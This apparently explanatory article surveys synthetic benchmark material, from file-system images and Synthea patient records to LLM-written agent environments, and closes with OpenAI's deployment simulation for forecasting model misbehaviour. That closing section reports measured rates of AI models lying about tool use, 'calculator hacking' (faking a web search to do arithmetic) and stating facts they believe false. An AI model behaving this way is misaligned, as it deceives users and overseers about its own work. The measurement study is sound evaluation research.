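Developers who test a search tool or a backup program need a disk full of files, which computer scientists call a file-system image. *Generating Realistic Impressions for File-System Benchmarking* (Agrawal, Arpaci-Dusseau and Arpaci-Dusseau, 2009) lists 13 published experiments that needed one and reports that the researchers mostly chose it arbitrarily. One team, for example, spread 1,000 files evenly over ten folders.

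Their own generator, Impressions, draws the image from fitted distributions. The default ones come from snapshots of more than 60,000 Windows PCs in a large company:

| Property | Model | Largest gap from the real distribution |
|---|---|---|
| File size | Lognormal, with a separate tail above 512 MB | 4% |
| Depth of files in the folder tree | Poisson, adjusted for the average file size at each depth | 5% |
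| File type | Measured shares of the most common types | 3% |
| Depth of folders | Simulated growth of the tree | 3% |

In a lognormal distribution, the logarithms of the values are normally distributed. Here the mean file size, about 270 KB, is far above the median, about 13 KB, because a few files are very large. At first Agrawal and colleagues used the lognormal curve alone. It gave roughly the right number of files of each size but the wrong distribution of bytes across file sizes, because it produced too few of the huge files that hold much of the data. So they added a tail, which contains only six files in 100,000.

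The program builds the folder tree one folder at a time. It picks each new folder's parent at random, with probability proportional to C + 2, where C is the number of subfolders the parent already has. A folder with eight subfolders is therefore five times as likely to get the next one as a folder with none.

The gaps in the table are small, but they come from comparing the images with the same data used to fit the curves. In a harder test, the team removed all file systems of 75 and 125 GB from the data and predicted their file sizes from the file systems of 10, 50 and 100 GB. The largest gaps in that test were 5% to 11%. None of these checks covers the link between a file's type and its size.

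### Making the files fill the disk

A user may ask for 1,000 files with a certain total size. Random draws rarely add up to it, and calculating the last file's size from the others, as engineers can with the angles of a junction, would often give an absurd size, or a negative one. Impressions instead works like this:

1. Draw 1,000 file sizes from the fitted distribution.
2. If the total is off by more than 5%, draw one more size.
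3. Swap sizes in and out to find 1,000 of them with a total closer to the target.
4. Accept the set if the total is within 5% and a statistical test finds no significant difference from the original distribution. Otherwise go back to step 2, and start afresh if too many extra draws have failed.

Agrawal and colleagues ran 20 trials for each of three target totals. When the target was close to the total the distribution normally gives, the program needed about 5% extra draws and always succeeded. A target of half that total was hardly more difficult. For a target of one and a half times that total, the program needed 41% extra draws, and two of the 20 trials failed.

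The constraint is purely arithmetic, so a tester could use the same procedure to make a shop's simulated orders add up to its monthly turnover.

### Which search tool looks better

The choice of file-system image can reverse a benchmark's result. Agrawal and colleagues compared two desktop search tools, Beagle and Google Desktop, by the size of the index each built. Beagle's index was larger on a disk of text files, and Google's was larger on a disk of binary files.

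They also varied one property at a time, looked for sudden drops in the share of files that Google Desktop indexed, and found that the tool ignored files more than about ten folders deep. They could estimate the effect of this limit from the fitted distribution, in which about 10% of files on a typical PC lie that deep.

Fitted sampling doesn't need physics, but here it did need measurements from tens of thousands of machines, and those are now about twenty years old. The file-system images that Impressions generates are also too crude for most agents. It names files with a counter and can fill text files with random words in realistic proportions. That is enough for measuring an index, but an agent that has to find last year's tax return would have nothing meaningful to read. It is not established whether any agent benchmark uses statistically generated file systems.

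### A case of appendicitis, step by step

Agents work on synthetic health records, many of which come from Synthea, an open-source program that simulates patients' whole lives. Walonoski, Kramer and colleagues introduced the program in *Synthea* (2018), and MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, develops it. *PySynthea* (2026) calls it a default tool for testing health software.

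According to MITRE's *Synthea Synthetic Data Overview*, Synthea draws each person's characteristics from census data and simulates them from birth, independently of everyone else. Each person passes through modules, most of which represent a disease. A module is a chart of states, such as "has appendicitis", joined by arrows that can have probabilities. Module builders take the probabilities from published statistics and the treatments from medical guidelines, never from an individual's record. Like the Aachen road templates, Synthea therefore contains only the dependencies that somebody wrote down.

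The appendicitis module was the first and is one of the simplest. Its default probabilities appear in MITRE's *Customizing Synthea Data*.

1. The module decides at random whether the person will ever get appendicitis, with a probability of 8.6% for males and 6.7% for females.
2. For those who will, it picks one of four branches, with probabilities of 26.3%, 42.3%, 22.1% and 9.3%. Rane (2026), in *Medblocks × HiGHmed*, describes this as branching by age.
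3. The person waits until the chosen time. Synthea's *Generic Module Framework* normally advances the clock by seven days at a time, and the other modules keep running meanwhile.
4. Appendicitis begins. A further draw splits patients 70 to 30, presumably according to whether the appendix ruptures.
5. The person goes to an emergency department. Only now does the illness enter the health record.
6. Doctors remove the appendix and the module ends, so nobody gets appendicitis twice.

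*Synthea Synthetic Patient Generation* (Hall, 2019) follows one such patient, a man born in March 1947. Nothing happens in this module until July 2013, when he arrives at the emergency department with a ruptured appendix. He has a blood test and surgery the same day and goes home four days later.

Synthea relies entirely on the people who write its modules to keep a simulated patient's life plausible. Rane's company adapted Synthea for German hospitals, which also wanted impossible records to test whether their systems would catch them. The developers wrote nonsensical modules, and the program simulated a pregnancy in a male patient and exported a record with no formal errors.

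### Realistic diseases, unrealistic outcomes

In *The validity of synthetic clinical data*, Chen, Chun and colleagues (2019) compared 1.2 million synthetic residents of Massachusetts with real statistics on the make-up of the population and on four measures that American health authorities and insurers use to judge the quality of care. One of the measures covers chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lung disease.

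| | Synthea | Massachusetts | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 18 to 64 | 64.5% | 64.5% | |
| Female | 51% | 51.6% | |
| Adults with high blood pressure | 30.9% | | 33.4% |
| Obese adults | 62.6% | 23.3% | |
| Screened for bowel cancer | 68.7% | 77.3% | 69.8% |
| Died within 30 days of admission for COPD | 0.7% | 7.0% | 8.0% |
| Complications after hip or knee replacement | 0% | 2.9% | 2.8% |
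| High blood pressure brought under control | 0% | 74.5% | 69.7% |

Age, sex and the frequency of high blood pressure match well because the program takes figures like these as inputs. The screening rate is also close to the national rate, although the paper's abstract gives Synthea's figure as 63% instead of 68.7%. Treatment outcomes are far off. None of the 241,311 synthetic patients with high blood pressure ever got it under control.

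Two of the other results rest on few patients. The COPD measure included 409 admissions, and with a looser definition the death rate rose to 4.7% or 5.7% (the paper gives both). In the other, 207 patients had a hip or knee replaced. At the real complication rate, about six of them would have had complications, and the chance of seeing none is roughly 0.2%. Missing codes are a more likely explanation than chance, because Chen and colleagues found a code for only one of the eight relevant complications anywhere in Synthea.

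They blame the guidelines. A guideline describes what doctors should do, so a module built from one leaves out missed appointments, wrong doses and treatments that fail. Each disease can then occur at a realistic rate but follow an unrealistic course. This would badly distort an agent test. If the task were to check whether patients' blood pressure was under control, an agent that always answered "no" would get full marks.

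The comparison used an early version of Synthea with 38 modules. Hall's list of additions from June 2019 includes one for weight loss, and Rane now speaks of hundreds of modules, so some of these gaps may have closed, but someone has to notice each gap before it can be fixed. Even the statistics for a single disease can be wrong. *Analyzing Medical Research Results Based on Synthetic Data and Their Relation to Real Data Results* reports that Synthea's own developers checked type 2 diabetes and found errors in the age at diagnosis and in survival.

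### Agents that read synthetic charts

At least one recent agent benchmark uses Synthea. *PatientFlowSynth* (Cuturrufo, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) builds 18,000 tasks from the charts of 225 synthetic patients. In each task, the agent searches one patient's chart and judges one or two claims, for example that the patient received a certain vaccine at the latest completed visit. It must label each claim as supported, refuted, lacking enough evidence or having conflicting evidence, and cite the records that justify the label.

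The researchers sampled the patient's history but designed the evidence that decides the answer. They took a chart from Synthea and edited it into four versions. In the vaccine example, one version contains a completed vaccination, one a vaccination marked "not done", one both of these, and one no relevant record. The question stays the same, and a program that searches each version by fixed rules supplies the correct answer.

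The charts follow FHIR, a standard format for health records, which marks a completed visit as "finished". The main experiment changed one line of the instructions to explain this, and GPT-5.6 Luna's success rate rose from 40.7% to 51.3%. Success required the right labels, exactly the right citations and, where needed, a complete search.

But when the chart lacked the evidence, the model recognised this less often with the note (29.3% of cases) than without it (49.2%). Without the note, it had failed to find the visit in 239 of these 900 cases. An agent that finds nothing tends to report insufficient evidence, which was the correct label here, so a benchmark that scored only the labels would have rewarded failed searches. In the 661 cases where the model found the visit both with and without the note, the note made almost no difference.

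Each of the four versions makes up a quarter of the tasks, which Cuturrufo and colleagues say does not reflect how often each situation occurs in clinical work. This choice affects the reported overall success rate. With the note, the model succeeded in 24.6% of the tasks with insufficient evidence, which implies about 60% in the others. Overall success would be about 57% if a tenth of real questions lacked sufficient evidence, and about 35% if seven tenths did. Synthea can't be used to estimate the real share, because it simulates patients but not the questions doctors ask about them.

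The team also ran a test on the charts of 74 real patients, from a public set of hospital records without names. When the instructions spelled out all the rules for judging evidence, Luna's success rate rose from 62.7% to 97.1%. The researchers had edited these charts too and asked different questions, so the test does not show whether scores on Synthea's charts carry over to real ones. While preparing the test, they had to drop every question about diagnoses, because the real records lacked a field that the scoring rules needed and that the synthetic charts contained. A format check would not have revealed this kind of difference. An official FHIR validator had found no errors in the synthetic charts, but it checks structure, and the record of Rane's pregnant man was also well-formed.

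Other developers of medical benchmarks avoid Synthea. *FHIR-AgentBench* (2025) uses real hospital records on the grounds that synthetic ones are too simple. Park, Chen and Dettmers (2026), in *Synthetic Hospital*, built 1,268 patients by having a language model join medical exam questions into longer histories. Physicians asked to tell these charts from real ones were right 53% of the time, barely better than guessing. But the mix of diseases comes from the exam material and deliberately does not match any real population. Park and colleagues wanted each chart to be a believable test case, which doesn't require knowing how common such a patient is.

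## Agent environments written by language models

People write Synthea's modules one disease at a time. Developers who need thousands of agent environments usually have a language model write them. The model invents a website or an office program, writes its tools, fills its database and sets the tasks, without anyone measuring real use or fitting a distribution to it.

Most of these systems, including Agent World Model, RandomWorld and Agent-World, are built to train agents. RandomWorld also comes with a small test set, and Agent-World's developers test their model between rounds of training. AGNI, which alters existing tasks, produces both tests and training material. If one task in ten is broken, training wastes some time and teaches the model a few wrong lessons, but in testing a tenth of the results are worthless. Developers can also train on whatever mix of tasks teaches the most, whether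 or not it resembles real use.

### From 100 website names to 1,000 environments

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, describe Agent World Model, which needs only the names of 100 popular websites to start. GPT-5 does the writing:

1. It invents services similar to the 100 websites. A classifier keeps those where users create or change records, which rules out news sites. Another filter drops any service too similar to an earlier one, and caps limit the commonest categories, such as online shops.
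2. It writes ten tasks for each service, with concrete details such as product numbers.
3. It works out which database tables the ten tasks need and fills them with sample records, so that every task can start.
4. It specifies the tools and then writes their code. Agents reach the tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to software.
5. For each task, it writes a program that compares the database before and after the agent's work. A language model reads this comparison and the record of what the agent did, then gives the verdict.

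The resulting 1,000 environments have 35 tools each on average and cost about $57 per hundred. They hold little data, with an average of 129 records in 18.5 tables, or about seven per table. A real shop may have dozens of customers with the same surname, but an agent in a simulated shop this small can read the whole customer list.

The program runs each database, set of records and piece of code as soon as GPT-5 has written it. If something fails, a model summarises the error message and GPT-5 tries again, up to five times. The tools must start and respond to a request to list them. The program allows up to 10% of the tables or records to fail. If there are still too many errors after the last attempt, it keeps the best version. More than 85% of the components worked the first time.

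The environments can contain bugs even when their code runs. In 100 of them, GPT-5.1 found bugs in 74 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 found bugs in 83. Wang and colleagues reviewed the bugs themselves and traced 44% to unusual inputs, such as an empty field, and 14% to operations that broke the database's own rules. Many of the bugs are harmless, and only about 4% of training runs hit an error in the environment. But by the two models' counts, bugs blocked 14% and 11.5% of the tasks. If a tester used these environments as a benchmark, a faultless agent would score at most 86% to 89%, unless the scoring accounted for failures caused by the environment.

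The two-part scoring in step 5 catches some mistakes that either half alone would miss. In one run, a misleading tool error led the agent to create a duplicate calendar event and add a session to it. Every later call succeeded, so the record of the run looked fine, but the database comparison showed that the event the user meant had not changed. The verdicts are fairly stable. GPT-5.1 judged 100 runs five times each and gave inconsistent verdicts on 9.2% of them.

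### What the benchmark gains show

Wang and colleagues trained three sizes of the open model Qwen3 on 526 of the environments by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets a reward for success. They then tested the models on three benchmarks made by others. BFCL tests whether a model calls the right function with the right values, τ²-bench simulates customer service, and MCP-Universe uses real tool servers. These are the scores before and after training, in percent:

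| Benchmark | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL, version 3 | 54.9 → 64.5 | 53.8 → 65.9 | 61.3 → 70.2 |
| τ²-bench | 15.8 → 22.6 | 26.4 → 33.5 | 36.7 → 39.0 |
| MCP-Universe | 6.2 → 6.7 | 6.7 → 11.2 | 8.4 → 12.3 |

Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026), a rival team, repeated the comparison with the 8-billion-parameter model in *Agent-World* and reproduced only some of the gains. The model's score on τ²-bench improved by a similar amount, from 26.2% to 34.4%. But its score on version 4 of BFCL went from 40.4% to 40.0%, and its score on MCP-Mark, another benchmark with realistic tools, stayed at 2.4%.

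The tool-calling format may explain the disagreement over BFCL. Wang and colleagues made every model use two general tools, one to list the available tools and one to call them, and their training rewards this format. Without this training, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 59.6% in BFCL's "non-live" category in their tests, but 90.2% in those by Dong and colleagues. Much of the improvement from training could therefore come from learning the format.

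### Tasks with a solution built in

Agent World Model writes a task first and then the tools to fit it. *Procedural Environment Generation for Tool-Use Agents* (Sullivan, Hartmann and Koller, 2025) describes RandomWorld, a system built at Saarland University that reverses this order by chaining tools together first and writing the task last.

It uses 73 types of data, such as month names, film titles and prices. Some types are subtypes of others, so an actor's name also counts as a person's name. Each type has a generator that produces random examples and a recogniser that checks whether a value belongs to it. To invent a tool, the program picks input and output types at random. GPT-4o then gives the tool a name and a description and rates its plausibility from 1 to 5. The program discards tools rated below 4, which removed about 89% of the candidates.

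To build a task, the program selects what information the user will supply and how many tool calls the solution should take, from two to eight. It picks a tool whose inputs are all available, adds the tool's outputs to the available data, and repeats. Then it removes any call that does not contribute to the final result and adds others until every call contributes. Finally, it fills in values and prompts GPT-4o to describe the chain as a request.

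In one example, the user asks for the lowest combined price of two items in an Amazon cart. One tool takes a position in the cart and returns the product, another takes a product and returns its price, and a third adds two prices. A tool's output can be passed to another tool only if it is the type that tool accepts, so the program would never pass a month to the tool that looks up prices. The question must have a solution, because the program built the solution before it had the question.

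A task's wording can still be too vague to lead anyone to that solution. For instance, GPT-4o may write a task that calls for "a series of arithmetic operations" without giving the order. A model therefore tries each task with extra help, receiving only the tools it needs, in the right order. The program drops the tasks the model fails, and about 60% of the generated environments remained.

Values with matching types can still be inconsistent with each other. The price generator returns a number between 1 and 5,000 regardless of the product. The program stores its answers, so an agent that asks twice gets the same price, but a tool that reports the cart total may return a number that differs from the sum of the prices. In effect, each value is drawn from a separate, invented marginal distribution.

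Training Qwen2.5-7B to imitate these environments' built-in solutions still improved its results on all eight measures that Sullivan and colleagues used. An environment can therefore be good for training without being realistic, so a better benchmark score after training is weak evidence that the environments resemble real use.

RandomWorld's own test set would have misled a developer about another model. After the same training, Llama-3.1-8B improved from 48% to 86% on the 276 test environments, even though all of their tools were new to it. But it fell from 24% to 9% on the easy questions of ToolQA, a benchmark with twelve working tools.

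### Real tools, but no record of how people use them

Agent-World, by Dong and colleagues at Renmin University of China and ByteDance, is a separate project from Agent World Model. They argue that invented environments often do not match how real services work. They take the themes for their own environments from the specifications of real MCP servers, the documentation of tools in public datasets, and product requirement documents, in which companies describe software they want built.

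For each theme, an agent searches the web for data, stores it in a database, and expands the database over several rounds. A coding agent writes the tools and their tests. The program keeps a tool if it compiles and passes more than half of its tests, a lenient standard that lets a tool fail two tests in five. The collection has 1,978 environments and 19,822 tools.

Data from the web can contain real dependencies. A table of flights, for example, would link each airline to the routes it flies, which RandomWorld's generators could not do. But Dong and colleagues do not use real usage frequencies. To create tasks, they have a model weight the link between every pair of tools: 3 if one tool needs the other's output, 2 if it could use it, and 1 if the two are unrelated. A random walk that favours heavier links then produces a sequence of calls, and a model writes a request that requires this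 sequence.

The weights describe which calls fit together, not how often people make them. In the shop from the earlier sections, issuing a refund and changing a delivery address might both need the output of an order lookup. Both links would get a weight of 3, even if customers asked for refunds fifty times as often as address changes. The program also makes tasks harder by lengthening the walks and following low-weight links more often. Records of real use could supply the missing frequencies, and OpenAI's deployment simulation, discussed later, starts from such records.

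The diagnostic part of Agent-World does not use frequencies either. In every round of training, it picks five environments at random from each of 20 categories and writes new tasks for them. An agent studies the model's failures and assigns more practice where the model is weak. After two rounds, the 14-billion-parameter model's score on the database tasks of MCP-Mark had risen from 29.5% to 38.1%. Concentrating on failures resembles importance sampling, but there is no baseline distribution from which to calculate correction weights. That does not matter for training, but a failure rate from these tests would weight all 20 categories equally, and hardly any real group of users divides its tasks that way.

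### Breaking a working environment on purpose

*When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) presents AGNI, a program for testing agents that operate a computer by typing commands in a terminal. AGNI starts from tasks that already work and changes something in the environment that agents take for granted, leaving the instructions and grading unchanged.

One task is to count the lines in some log files that contain words such as "ERROR". AGNI stored the files in a text encoding that puts a zero byte between the letters, so an ordinary search finds nothing. In one run, GPT-5.4-mini treated the result as suspect, inspected the raw bytes and counted correctly. In another, the larger GPT-5.5 also treated the zero counts as suspect, but it repeated the search and reported them anyway.

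GPT-5.5 plays every part in producing these changes:

1. It attempts the original task eight times, and AGNI keeps the task if at least one attempt succeeds.
2. It reads the attempts and lists what they took for granted, such as permission to write to a certain folder.
3. It proposes changes that would break one of these assumptions, makes them, and writes a solution adapted to each.
4. AGNI runs both solutions in the altered environment. The adapted one must pass and the original one must fail.
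5. GPT-5.5 attempts the altered task eight times without being told of the change. At least one attempt must succeed, every success must involve adapting to the change, and no attempt may cheat.

Step 4 is stricter than anything in the other three systems. It runs two programs, which together show that the task is still possible and that the change matters.

Singh and colleagues also check realism, which the other three projects barely do. GPT-5.5 scores each change from 1 to 5 for plausibility and for fidelity. A plausibility score of 1 means that the condition would not occur outside a test, and 5 means that it is a documented or widely recognised kind of failure. A fidelity score of 1 means that the change imitates the condition incoherently, and 5 means that it reproduces the condition almost exactly. GPT-5.5 receives the instructions and the altered files but not the solutions or the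 grading, and it has to cite evidence before giving each score.

Across the 345 pairs of original and altered tasks in the evaluation sets, the mean score was 3.77 for plausibility and 4.44 for fidelity. No change got a 1 for plausibility, and 72% got at least a 4. The scores did not affect which changes AGNI accepted, but Singh and colleagues later used them, together with measures of difficulty, to select a varied set. The model that invented the changes also scored them, judging each change once, and the study reports no comparison with human ratings. The scores also don't measure how common a fault is, so a well-documented fault gets a 5 for plausibility whether it affects one computer in ten or one in a million.

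Seven models attempted every task five times. Their average success fell on all three sources of tasks:

| Source of the tasks | Pairs | Original | Altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endless Terminals | 140 | 84.1% | 53.4% |
| TB-Lite | 118 | 63.6% | 37.6% |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 87 | 56.2% | 39.8% |

The models' ranking also changed. On the Endless Terminals tasks, GPT-5.4-mini beat DeepSeek-V4-Flash in the original environments (94.5% to 89.4%) but did worse than it in the altered ones (61.9% to 74.2%). Anyone whose computers are set up unusually would be wrong to choose between them on the original benchmark alone. When the instructions disclosed the change, the models recovered about 72% of the lost success on average, so most of the difficulty was in working out what had changed.

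AGNI keeps only changes that defeat a working solution, so these drops do not measure how much success agents would lose in everyday use. Nobody has counted how many real sessions contain such a change, but if one in fifty did, a 30.7-point drop would lower overall success by about 0.6 points.

### Checks that stand in for physics

The four systems have no laws of motion to reject a bad environment. They use checks that a computer can run instead, and each leaves something open:

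| Requirement | How a system checks it | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Programs run | Agent World Model starts the tools and lists them | Tools that start but do the wrong thing |
| Types match | RandomWorld offers a tool only inputs it can accept | A pencil that costs 4,000 dollars |
| Records are consistent | Agent World Model's databases reject an order without a customer | A customer who orders 400 sofas every week |
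| Tasks are solvable | Agent-World keeps a task if an agent solves it at least twice in five attempts | A solvable task that nobody would ever set |

These checks work well for validity, and they improve on physics in one respect, because a program can apply most of them exactly and with very little computation. But they may not be independent of whoever builds the environment, as friction is, because the model that writes a tool often writes its test too. If the refund tool is written as if refunds always go through immediately, when in fact they don't, the task and the scoring program will contain the same mistake, and every check will pass.

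Requiring an agent to solve each task also changes the mix of tasks. If an agent solves a task with probability p at each attempt, the task passes Agent-World's check with probability

1 − (1 − p)⁵ − 5p(1 − p)⁴.

A task the agent solves half the time has an 81% chance of being kept, while one it solves a tenth of the time has an 8% chance. AGNI requires only one success in eight attempts, which keeps 57% of these harder tasks. Sullivan and colleagues acknowledge that their check may needlessly remove the most difficult tasks. Without it, they would still know that a correct chain of calls exists, but not that the instructions are clear enough to find it.

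Agent World Model keeps only tasks that an agent can complete, so it also lacks tasks in which the right answer is to refuse, as the shop's agent should with some refunds. Its training penalises a model for not calling a tool. After training, the 8-billion-parameter model's score on the part of BFCL that tests for made-up calls fell from 76.4% to 70.8%, though the scores of the other two sizes hardly changed.

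The survey by Li, Jin and colleagues shows the same imbalance across the field. To check correctness, developers run the code in isolation, write tests for it, or carry out a known solution and compare the final database state with the expected one. The evaluation of diversity, complexity and fidelity "remains under-researched", and Li, Jin and colleagues warn that this weakens the credibility of synthetic environments. For environments made of code, the main fidelity checks they describe are comparison with the designer's intent and expert review.

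### The same few ideas a thousand times

A language model asked for a thousand different services tends to repeat similar ones. Agent World Model uses filters and caps to prevent this, and Wang and colleagues measured whether they worked. They converted each environment's description, database structure and tool list into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then calculated the distances between environments. As the collection grew, the average distance stayed steady and the number of topics kept rising. No two environments shared a function.

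A random sample of 100 names from the collection, however, includes several groups of similar services. Three are pet-sitting networks: PawSitter, SitBuddy and WalkLoop. If the sample is typical, the full collection has about 30 such networks, although a count of three allows only a rough estimate. LootPlaza and SkinMart have the same subtitle, "Virtual Goods Marketplace". Twelve names include the word "Hub", and FlowMesh, FlowPay and FlowTrack share a prefix. The filter evidently lets similar services through, and two shops can sell the same goods without sharing any code.

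Even without such repeats, average distance would be the wrong measure for a tester who wants representative environments, because it increases as the environments become more varied. A thousand services from a thousand different trades would score very well, even if nine out of ten real requests concerned email and calendars. The caps cause a similar problem. They stop GPT-5 from writing too many online shops, but Wang and colleagues did not base them on how much people shop online.

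There is also evidence that a model's habits matter little. When Wang and colleagues had different models write 100 environments each, the average distance between environments by the same model was 0.34 for GPT-5, 0.31 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.35 for Qwen3.5. They conclude that the variety comes from the procedure, not the model. The figures show that none of the three is much more repetitive than the others. But three models could be equally varied and still overlook the same things, especially as they all followed the same procedure. Measuring the distance from one model's environments to another's would be a better test. If GPT-5's environments were as close to Claude's as to each other, adding a second model would contribute little that was new.

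RandomWorld avoids part of the problem by choosing the types and the order of the calls at random. Sullivan and colleagues think this produces more complex tasks than a language model would produce alone, though they did not test that separately. The next step reintroduces the model's bias, because GPT-4o screens the tools for plausibility and rejects nearly nine in ten. Some of the rejected tools were surely nonsense, but others may have been odd tools of the kind that real companies have, and a coverage audit that relied on the same model might miss them too.

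Adding training environments keeps improving the model's scores, but by less and less. As Dong and colleagues increased the number of environments from none to 1,978, the average score on four groups of benchmark tasks rose from 18.4% to 38.5%, with the largest gains before 500. They suggest that the early environments supply the most important missing situations and the later ones only refine the model's skills. The gains would also shrink in much the same way if the later environments increasingly repeated the earlier ones.

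## Replaying real use: OpenAI's deployment simulation

Agent-World and similar systems invent requests because their developers have no record of what people ask agents to do. OpenAI has one in its ChatGPT logs. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) uses these logs to forecast how often a new model will misbehave, then compares the forecasts with what happened after release. Of the published work on testing AI models, this comes closest to the road engineers' practice of sampling from measurements.

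### One new reply to an old conversation

The method, which they call deployment simulation, has five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation only up to that message.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Fix the grading instructions for every kind on the list and count how often each occurs. That share is the forecast.
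5. After release, grade real conversations with the new model in the same way and compare.

For the returns agent, the shop would take last month's customer chats, cut each one off after a random customer message, and let the new agent answer.

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, roughly 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and 700,000 with GPT-5.4. A program first removed identifying information. The sample covered only users who allow OpenAI to train on their chats, and excluded business customers, coding agents and any conversation with an attached file, so the forecasts apply only to the remaining traffic. A GPT-5 model graded each reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hate speech to lying about tool use.

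Like replayed traffic, a recorded user can't react to anything new. Deployment simulation avoids this problem by stopping after one reply, before the user has to respond. In preliminary experiments, simulating further turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts. However, the old model wrote all the earlier replies, so the method can't show how a conversation would have gone if the new model had taken part from the start.

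### Why nothing is fitted

The forecast for one kind of misbehaviour is a plain average,

r̂ = (1/n) Σᵢ f(hᵢ),

where hᵢ is the opening of a recorded conversation, n is the number of openings, and f(hᵢ) is 1 if the new model misbehaves in its reply and 0 if not. This is how a tester would estimate a failure rate from random draws, except that every draw is something a user actually wrote. Nobody chooses parameters or estimates a density. Statisticians call this resampling.

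Resampling recorded conversations gives complaints realistic wording, which sampling from fitted distributions does not. The wording depends on more factors than a template could list, such as the customer's mood and the product, but a recorded conversation already reflects all of them in the right combination. De Gelder and colleagues penalise generators that merely repeat their data, but repetition does less harm in deployment simulation because the samples are far larger and the replies are new.

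The drawback is that resampling can't produce an opening that nobody wrote. A road engineer can set a template's lane width to 3.2 m even if the map has no lanes that wide, but the shop can't get a customer who returns six items by resampling its logs if no customer ever did.

Deployment simulation also cannot reliably detect rare failures. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), OpenAI's summary for general readers, puts the limit at about one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. Williams and colleagues suggest importance sampling as a remedy but have not yet tried it.

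### Forecasts for GPT-5.4

The main test was GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026. These are some of the results, per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Stating facts it believes to be false | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
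| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first row shows the method's best result. Lying about tools became three times as common, and the forecast was within 5% of the new rate. The worst result, in the last row, was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for something. Calculator hacking was 21 times as common as forecast.

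Williams and colleagues compared the method with two simpler ones. The first, Challenging Prompts, is a set of real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. OpenAI already uses it for its safety reports, and it covers only the categories of forbidden content. Over three releases, 13 rates in these categories changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment simulation predicted the direction correctly for 12 of them (92%) and Challenging Prompts for seven (54%). Three of the six that Challenging Prompts missed were for extremist content, where its prompts produced no failures from any model and so could not predict a change. Without those three, deployment simulation would be right on nine out of ten and Challenging Prompts on seven.

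The second alternative is to assume that nothing changes. Williams and colleagues had registered in advance the hypothesis that simulation would beat this, and the data did not support it (p = 0.66). They scored each forecast by

L = −[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N,

where p is the forecast rate and K the number of misbehaving replies among N real ones. Lower is better. Simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories but slightly worse on average.

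That average depends heavily on the most common behaviours. A 2.5-fold error on false facts counts more than a 21-fold error on calculator hacking, because false facts are so much more frequent. Simulation would have scored better than the alternative if the false-facts category were left out, and clearly worse if lying about tools were left out.

Simulation did better where rates changed a lot. Of the 20 categories, 11 had rates that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in eight of these the simulation's forecast was closer to the new rate than the old rate was. But nobody knows before release which rates will change, and a forecast of no change is bound to do badly when only rates that changed are counted. A developer needs to know how far to trust a forecast of a large change. In eight categories, the forecast for GPT-5.4 differed from GPT-5.2's real rate by a factor of at least 1.5.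 The real rate then moved in the predicted direction in five and in the opposite direction in three (harassment, false facts and calculator hacking).

One problem is that a constant error in the simulation looks like a change in the model. Simulating the old model too, and comparing the two simulations, cancels out this error. For hate, the simulated rate rose from 14.3 with GPT-5.2 to 25.1 with GPT-5.4, and the real rate rose by more.

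Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and real rates on a logarithmic scale, across 60 pairs of category and release. This is weaker evidence of forecasting accuracy than it seems, because some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others in every model, so almost any sensible forecast will correlate with the real rates. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation is about 0.88 for the forecasts and about 0.87 if GPT-5.2's old rates are used instead.

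The team registered only the first set of forecasts before the release, on 6 March. They then improved the simulation and registered a second set on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. Afterwards they corrected two errors, both of which had favoured their method. With the errors corrected, their method still estimated rates better than Challenging Prompts (p = 0.047), but they no longer treat this advantage as a confirmed prediction.

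The search for unlisted misbehaviour (step 3) has succeeded once. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the search found it when the team later simulated that release. It was fairly common, so this is weak evidence that the search would find a rarer behaviour. For GPT-5.4, a search of about 700,000 real conversations found nothing new. A behaviour at the team's threshold rate of just under 0.003% would have appeared about 20 times in that sample. The team's conclusion depends on the assumption that the search finds every behaviour that appears at least ten times.

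### Changed inputs or an unfaithful environment

A forecast can be wrong because users ask the new model different things, or because the simulation does not treat the model as the real product would. Williams and colleagues separated the two by running GPT-5.4 a second time, on openings taken from its own conversations after release. Write r(5.4→5.2) for the misbehaviour rate when GPT-5.4 answers openings from GPT-5.2's traffic, r(5.4→5.4) for the rate on openings from its own traffic, and r(5.4) for the real rate. Then

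r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4→5.4)] × [r(5.4→5.4) / r(5.4)].

The first bracket compares the same model in the same simulation on old and new inputs, so it isolates the effect of the change in inputs. The second compares simulation and reality on the same kind of inputs, so it isolates the effect of the environment. The two effects can cancel out. If the old inputs double the rate and the simulation halves it, the forecast will match the real rate.

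The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The forecast for calculator hacking was off by a factor of 21, so the environment must account for a factor of at least eight. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was a difference between the software they used to run the model and the software behind ChatGPT. They have since fixed this difference.

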